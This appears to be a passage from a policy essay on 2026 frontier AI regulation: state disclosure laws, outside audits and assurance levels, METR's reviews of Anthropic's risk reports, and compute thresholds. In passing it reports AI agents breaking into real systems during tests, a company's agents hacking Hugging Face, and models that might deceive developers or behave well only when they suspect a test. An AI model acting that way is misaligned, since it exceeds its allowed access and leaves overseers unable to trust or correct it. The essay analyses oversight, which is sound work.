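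Whether the change leads to anything stronger depends largely on how Anthropic uses its influence over legislation. In October 2026 a draft bill that it had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. When another critic, Nathan Calvin, faulted Anthropic's response to the leak, Amodei pointed to the company's support for California's disclosure law and for export controls. His November essay goes further, proposing a law to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is much like the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, extended to every frontier developer. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, he also wants the law to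 make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more powerful ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

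## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause because it was only company policy. A law is harder to undo but also harder to pass. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker one, which mostly requires companies to disclose how they handle risk. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own versions.

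### What California gave up

The strict bill was state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with some modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The bill would also have banned the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

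To check compliance, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have asked a court for damages or an order to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

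Even SB 1047 was a partial measure. It left out smaller models, and it would have required developers only to take reasonable care, not to prove that a model was safe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. Although he insisted on evidence, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress.

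The worry about small models is an odd reason to veto the bill, because the obvious remedy was to extend the bill to cover them. Newsom instead convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the new bill as much narrower than its predecessor. The state senate had passed it 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

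SB 53 kept the published safety policy, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections. The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 53* by the bill tracker GovBuddy, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

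The ban on releasing dangerous models, the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit are gone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty for violating one of them is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

SB 53 also uses SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts even a well-funded start-up from most duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Newsom's worry about false security therefore applies at least as much to the law he signed as to the bill he vetoed. The best defence of SB 53 is that it offers less assurance of safety, since the legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need further laws.

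SB 53's most valuable provision is probably the one that makes a company's own policy enforceable. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes misleading statements about it. But the company writes the framework and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise in the framework like Anthropic's old commitment to pause would therefore be binding only until the company withdrew it. The law also gives company lawyers a reason to recommend modest promises, which are easier to keep.

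### One template in three states

New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they themselves determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The bill set the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

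Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the act with California's law. Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the original text, omits the release ban.

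Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act repeats California's definitions and ten topics almost word for word and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Some duties in the final act start earlier.

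| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report every year |
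| What large developers must send the state in confidence | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
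| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but in all three states the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Members of the public cannot sue for these penalties. In Illinois, for example, only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

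New York's law is stronger than the table suggests. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose running costs are paid by the companies the law regulates. The office can write new rules, including further reporting requirements, without new legislation. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. But New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, while the other two states protect employees who work on catastrophic risks.

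Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats New York's law as another separate state standard, mainly because of its shorter reporting deadline. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) gives more weight to the overlap, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore largely meet both laws with one set of documents, which makes the laws easy to obey and probably made the second and third easier to pass.

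### What the first year can show

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The fullest study of how to implement it is *Trust but Verify*, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. They present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, much as Casper and colleagues had recommended. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and it lets officials check what the companies say. One of the report's writers has since moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law.

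Most leading developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill's text, and many published reports with their new models. Frameworks and reports published in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. Its effect should show up at companies that had published little, and in how complete and honest the documents are. The law sets no minimum level of detail. A year after it passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list three choices for California to make: how much detail to require, which companies to cover, and how to sort incoming incident reports.

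The confidential disclosures are even harder to judge. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to report on incidents to the legislature and the governor until January 2027, and then only in anonymous, aggregated form. There may have been many reports in 2026 or none. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies withheld reports, or that the law did not require any.

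The last explanation is plausible because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt or damage exceeds $1 billion. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, the event would have fitted the first three categories only if someone had been hurt or the harm had been catastrophic. Whether it fitted the fourth depends on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls.

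SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a company's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 53's narrower definition may be its most damaging concession, because the law mainly produces evidence and near misses are the best warning a regulator is likely to get. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

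California's law would also be difficult to enforce against a company that merely publishes a thin framework. The attorney general would have to prove that a vague document fails to describe the company's "approach", a word companies can interpret broadly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but that case does not show whether the state would pursue a company over a thin framework alone. New York's law should be easier to enforce because it requires a developer to describe in detail how it handles each topic.

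### The complaint about half measures

In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards and two co-authors criticize the kind of lawmaking that produced these statutes. They describe half measures as often procedural, narrow or hard to enforce, and discuss four types: transparency, incremental technical fixes such as reducing bias, standards that companies set for themselves, and tools that give individuals control over their data.

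They see some use in transparency, but argue that looking into a system does not necessarily show anyone how it works, and that knowing how it works does not fix its problems. Someone must have the power to act on the information, and the people affected need rights they can enforce. They support this with the history of privacy law, in which companies turned assessments and similar procedures into box-ticking that left their business models intact. Self-imposed standards have the same weakness. An ethics code or an advisory board that cannot change a product's design amounts to "guardrail theater", a phrase they credit to Mary Madden.

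They argue that a half measure adopted on its own can be worse than an obviously inadequate law, because it gives the impression that legislators have done enough. Newsom also worried about false security, but he responded by vetoing a strict bill, whereas they want stricter ones. Their proposed duties of care and loyalty would require companies to avoid foreseeable harm and to put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. They also want rules about how companies design AI systems, bans on the most dangerous uses, and a right for injured people to sue. Above all, they want legislators to stop treating AI systems as inevitable and to ask whether some of them should exist.

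SB 53 fits much of this description. It is mostly a transparency law, the companies write the standards, and ordinary people cannot sue for its penalties. SB 1047 was closer to what Hartzog and his co-authors recommend, since it combined a duty of reasonable care with a ban on some releases. Even the Illinois audit would not satisfy them, because they count audits among the procedural tools that companies have learned to tolerate.

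But Hartzog and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions on jobs, housing, health care and benefits, where the harm is already happening and victims can sue. A right to sue is much less useful against a danger that has not yet occurred and could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Unlike a voluntary ethics code, SB 53 also lets the state penalise a company for ignoring its own framework. Hartzog and colleagues object to half measures as substitutes for stronger rules, not as parts of a larger system, and they call tools of this kind a necessary start.

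The main reply to their criticism is that a weak law can prepare the way for a strong one. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for giving the state the information it needs to deal with risks as they emerge, while leaving companies free to experiment. A state needs to receive incident reports before its staff can learn how to read them. New York's new office will have permanent funding and the power to write rules before the state has agreed on what the strict rules should be. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change which models and developers the law covers, so the subject will keep coming back to the legislature.

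This reply is stronger for New York than for California. California officials receive summaries written by developers, who can propose their own reasonable schedule for sending them, and reading these summaries does not teach officials how to test a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California must strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems.

A legal minimum also makes it harder for a careless company to gain an advantage by publishing nothing. The minimum is low, though, and helps most if legislators later raise it.

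### Did the weaker laws block stronger ones?

If these laws had crowded out stricter ones, legislators would probably have lost interest after passing them. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) predicted in February that targeted state regulation would spread, converge and settle over the next few years. It spread and converged but did not settle. Less than five months later, Illinois added its audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification.

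The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one in SB 1047. Both require the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, and the lead auditor to sign and certify the results. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Less than two years later, Illinois enacted the similar clause as part of a law copied largely from the weaker bill that replaced SB 1047.

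Other parts of SB 1047 have reappeared in Congress. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to be able to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Hartzog and his co-authors recommend this sort of outright prohibition for the most dangerous systems.

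By early December there were three broader federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
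- The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

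None of these three federal proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. But all three would give officials the power to stop a dangerous model, which SB 53 does not. They also go further in this respect than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which relied on the developer's judgement and on lawsuits by the attorney general.

The disclosure laws did not cause all of this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. WLRN connects many of the bills to the attack on Hugging Face that summer. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. Given these shocks, Congress might have produced strong proposals even if California had passed no law.

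The states did influence the content of federal bills. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the draft's rules for frontier developers draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft uses the same $500 million revenue test. Illinois is better evidence that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, because its legislators built directly on California's text and the governor signed the result before most of the summer's security incidents became public, although Mythos came earlier.

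New York offers the best evidence that weaker laws crowd out stricter ones. Its legislature had passed a bill with a release ban, and Governor Hochul had it rewritten to match California's SB 53, which had no such ban. Without SB 53 as an alternative, Hochul might have accepted something stricter. She might also have vetoed the bill, as Governor Newsom had done with a California bill the year before. SB 53 seems to have limited how strict New York's law could be while making it more likely that the state would enact one.

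There is little sign that the laws reassured the public. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. SB 53 was already law by then, though many respondents had probably never heard of it. Legislators are more likely to feel that they have done enough, but their behaviour so far does not suggest that they do.

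Judging by the record since 2025, the disclosure laws probably did not greatly reduce the chance of a strict law, but the record cannot show that they raised it. Proposals are also much easier to produce than laws, and the strongest new duty any state has enacted, the Illinois audit, does not begin until 2028. Audits may start sooner at the federal level. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

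The disclosure laws could still crowd out stronger ones if Congress copied them and stopped the states from going further. OpenAI's plan is for Congress to copy both recent and pending state laws, which Khan (2026) describes as "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have moved the safety laws of all three states to the federal level.

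None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The proposals' prospects are uncertain. In September President Trump dismissed the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said Congress should not rush AI legislation. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could survive a veto.

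## Outside audits when auditors are scarce

The disclosure laws mostly rely on companies to describe their own safety practices. An outside auditor who can read confidential documents and question staff could find out whether a company follows the practices it publishes, and whether those practices are enough. Few people are qualified to do this work, and for now companies decide which auditors to let in. Anyone who wants audits soon has to choose between examining a few companies thoroughly and examining many superficially.

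### What auditors would check

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), comes from Brundage's institute, AVERI, and dozens of co-authors elsewhere. It calls for auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

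Outside auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. Testers might establish that a public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but the company's staff may use an unreleased model without filters every day. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. Someone may split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces across separate conversations with the chatbot. Thieves may copy the model's weights and run it without the company's protections. Brundage and colleagues call mistakes of this kind "abstraction errors" and note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

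Testing a model can require little more than an account with generous usage limits, but auditing a company requires versions of its models with the safeguards switched off, records of past incidents and release decisions, and interviews with staff. At the more demanding levels, auditors would also check how the company uses its computing power, since unexplained use could point to an undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

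METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has also moved towards assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) described periodic company-wide assessments as much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it is publicly released. This judgment was about misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

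Preparing for an outside review can itself expose problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

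### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
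| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
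| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as companies no more than about a year behind the best models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

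An AAL-1 auditor trusts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor checks it against direct evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. These two levels are the 80/20 version of auditing. They suit an honest company in a hurry, whose failures are mostly oversights and skipped steps. They are much less useful against a company that sets out to cheat, and could easily miss something like Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Brundage gives as an example of cutting corners. The findings also go out of date within weeks if the company changes its systems, so even good yearly audits need some monitoring between them.

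### A few deep audits or many shallow ones

Whether Brundage is right to concentrate scarce auditors on the leading companies depends on how the risk is spread. With 25 companies, for example, there might be enough auditors for either five deep audits, which each remove 60% of a company's risk, or 25 shallow ones, which each remove 15%. Shallow audits of every company would remove 15% of the total risk. Deep audits of the five leading companies would remove more than that if those companies accounted for more than a quarter of the risk (0.15 ÷ 0.60). The deep audits would remove 12% of the total if risk were spread evenly, and 30% if the five companies accounted for half of it.

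That calculation treats the companies' risks as separate amounts that add up. This is roughly right for dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model that escapes or sabotages research. Brundage's priorities are reasonable for these dangers because the leading companies will probably be the first to have models capable of escape or sabotage, and because each company that improves its controls makes everybody somewhat safer.

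Misuse is different because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose six companies have models that could help make the same weapon. After thorough audits, five of the models refuse 99% of dangerous requests, while the sixth, which nobody has audited, refuses 20%. A competent attacker will use the sixth. The audits therefore protected the public only until the sixth model became capable enough to help make the weapon. That delay is valuable if governments use it to stockpile vaccines or repair vulnerable software. Otherwise, the unaudited company becomes the greater danger once its model can help, even though it is far behind the leaders.

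Open-weight models make this worse because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues designed their scheme for models whose weights stay private, and say that only part of it applies to open-weight models. They also warn that if only responsible companies volunteer for audits, those companies bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the least responsible ones.

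Giving the leading companies deep audits and everyone else a quick check for gross failures is probably better than using only one kind of audit, and is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend. A company with no working filters is likely to fail even a three-week test. A careful company will pass that test whether or not it has subtler problems, so the result reveals little. The companies most likely to fail a quick check have the least reason to volunteer for one, so it would have to be compulsory.

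### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's work at Anthropic is among the best evidence of what outside reviewers can achieve now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also expected monitoring and other controls to stop much of the harm if these judgements were wrong.

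In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had received more material for some earlier reviews, including its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, for which Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. The October review would fall short of AAL-1 on the AVERI scale, which includes tests of the AI system itself at that level.

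They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, which is a strong argument for audits over disclosure alone.

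Anthropic itself had listed limitations that help explain the lack of confidence. Its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believed, and some forms of misalignment might appear only in circumstances that testers had not tried. A dangerous model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could produce much the same results as a harmless one.

A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited abilities also becomes less reliable as those abilities grow. Two weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's progress was therefore weakening the main reason for reassurance in October.

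The later finding came from a much deeper investigation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The two reviews dealt with different questions, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show the difference between shallow and deep work. But reviewers who had only Anthropic's written account probably could not have established how far it was from the company's own data.

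METR's independence depends partly on AI companies' goodwill. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the longer study during the project, and that the co-author declined. METR's new rules would require a person in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when auditors are scarce, because the companies want to hire the same people who are qualified to audit them.

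Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compares the arrangement to bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of examined practice. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some areas unexamined. That seems right, though six well-placed people could cover a narrow set of risks, which is all Brundage asks for at this stage.

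### When the evidence is too thin

"The risk is low" and "we found no sign of high risk" justify very different levels of confidence. METR's review of an earlier Risk Report shows the difference most clearly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. That May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

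METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it, writing that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A company with a less capable model and an equally poor argument could have received the same favourable verdict, and would have been no better prepared for its next model.

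An auditor's report of low risk is weaker evidence the more often the auditor would miss a high risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models pose a high risk, and an auditor always reports low risk when the risk is low. If the auditor's methods would miss a high risk 80% of the time, a report of low risk reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 8%. If they would miss it 10% of the time, the same report reduces the chance to about 1%. METR's doubts about the methods used in October suggest that readers should be less reassured by its verdict than the word "low" implies.

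Financial auditors give an adverse opinion if the accounts are seriously wrong, and a disclaimer of opinion if they could not get enough evidence to judge. AI auditors need a similar distinction, and regulators need to decide what happens after a disclaimer. If it counted as a pass, companies would benefit from producing little evidence, but if it counted as a failure, it could halt development at every frontier developer, since none can yet prove that a very capable model is safe. A reasonable compromise would be to give the company a deadline for producing the missing evidence and restrict the model's riskiest uses until it does.

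### Compulsory audits and the bottleneck

The Illinois act deals with the scarcity of auditors mainly by limiting its yearly audits to developers with revenue above $500 million and delaying them until 2028. Auditors will have to assess a company's internal controls, but the company writes the safety framework those controls support, so auditors could find the controls excellent even if the framework is weak.

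Companies of this size can afford the audit, since even an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost less than 0.2% of their revenue. But the law gives them little financial reason to buy a thorough one, because the maximum penalty for a first violation is also $1 million. If they choose and pay their own auditors, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required, they can also look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting this with standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

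The FRONTIER Act would build some of this into federal law. The details here come from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, which described the version that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. Trahan has since revised the bill. Under the July version, large developers would undergo yearly independent audits of whether they followed their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. These assessors would judge whether the framework, if followed perfectly, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, and the bill would regulate their conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would review the market every year for capacity,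 barriers to entry and independence.

The bill would thus reserve the scarcest expertise for the few companies that are probably the most dangerous. Like Brundage's plan, it would also leave many of the less capable developers without a judgement of whether their policies are any good.

amuse on X objects that only a handful of organisations might qualify as assessors. Appointments could then take months, and a rejected company might never learn why it had failed. An established company can keep an assessor on retainer and absorb the delay, whereas a young one may run out of money. Assessors might also treat the leaders' methods as the only responsible ones. The newsletter wants Congress to require published waiting times and written reasons for rejections, and to consider letting companies take valid evidence from one assessor to another. It thinks a yearly review of the market would come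 too late if the shortage had already formed.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the bill's heaviest duty falls on the incumbents and a laboratory of a dozen engineers would not need a licensed assessor at all. It applies more strongly to the yearly audits, where smaller companies would compete with much richer ones for the same auditors. Licensing more assessors would shorten waits, but if Congress did this by lowering the standards, companies could choose lenient assessors. Waits matter less if auditors work continuously inside a company, as they would under AAL-3, than if every release needs a new appointment.

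AVERI, which calls itself a think tank, does not intend to supply many of the additional auditors needed. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could take up the work, or that new companies might. A legal duty with a known start date gives them a reason to train people, and the long delay in Illinois has the advantage of giving them time to do so. The White House's deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors leaves no time for training, so the first audits under it will probably be shallow or depend on the few groups that already do this work.

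Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits alone are inadequate and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. A government agency would not depend on the companies for fees or access, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of auditors. Private audits could help by training some of the people it needs, but they could also make government review less likely if Congress took an audit report as proof that somebody had already dealt with the problem.

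## Computing thresholds that decide which models are regulated

Auditors and regulators can't examine every AI model, so they need an easy way to decide which ones to examine. Most laws on frontier AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers take on extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set threshold. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be a better way to choose, but no government has enough expert time to do it.

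### How to count operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* includes only the parameters used.

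Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Meta has released Llama models of both sizes. Austria's regulator puts the larger model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

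A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they run and the share of their capacity in use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, with a 30% margin of error.

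| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What crossing it triggers | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Incident reports; for large companies, also a safety framework and risk summaries | Same as California |
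| Revenue test | None | $500 million a year for most duties | Same as California |

A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can argue that it is not among the most advanced models, but must comply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are great enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

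### The case for a crude first filter

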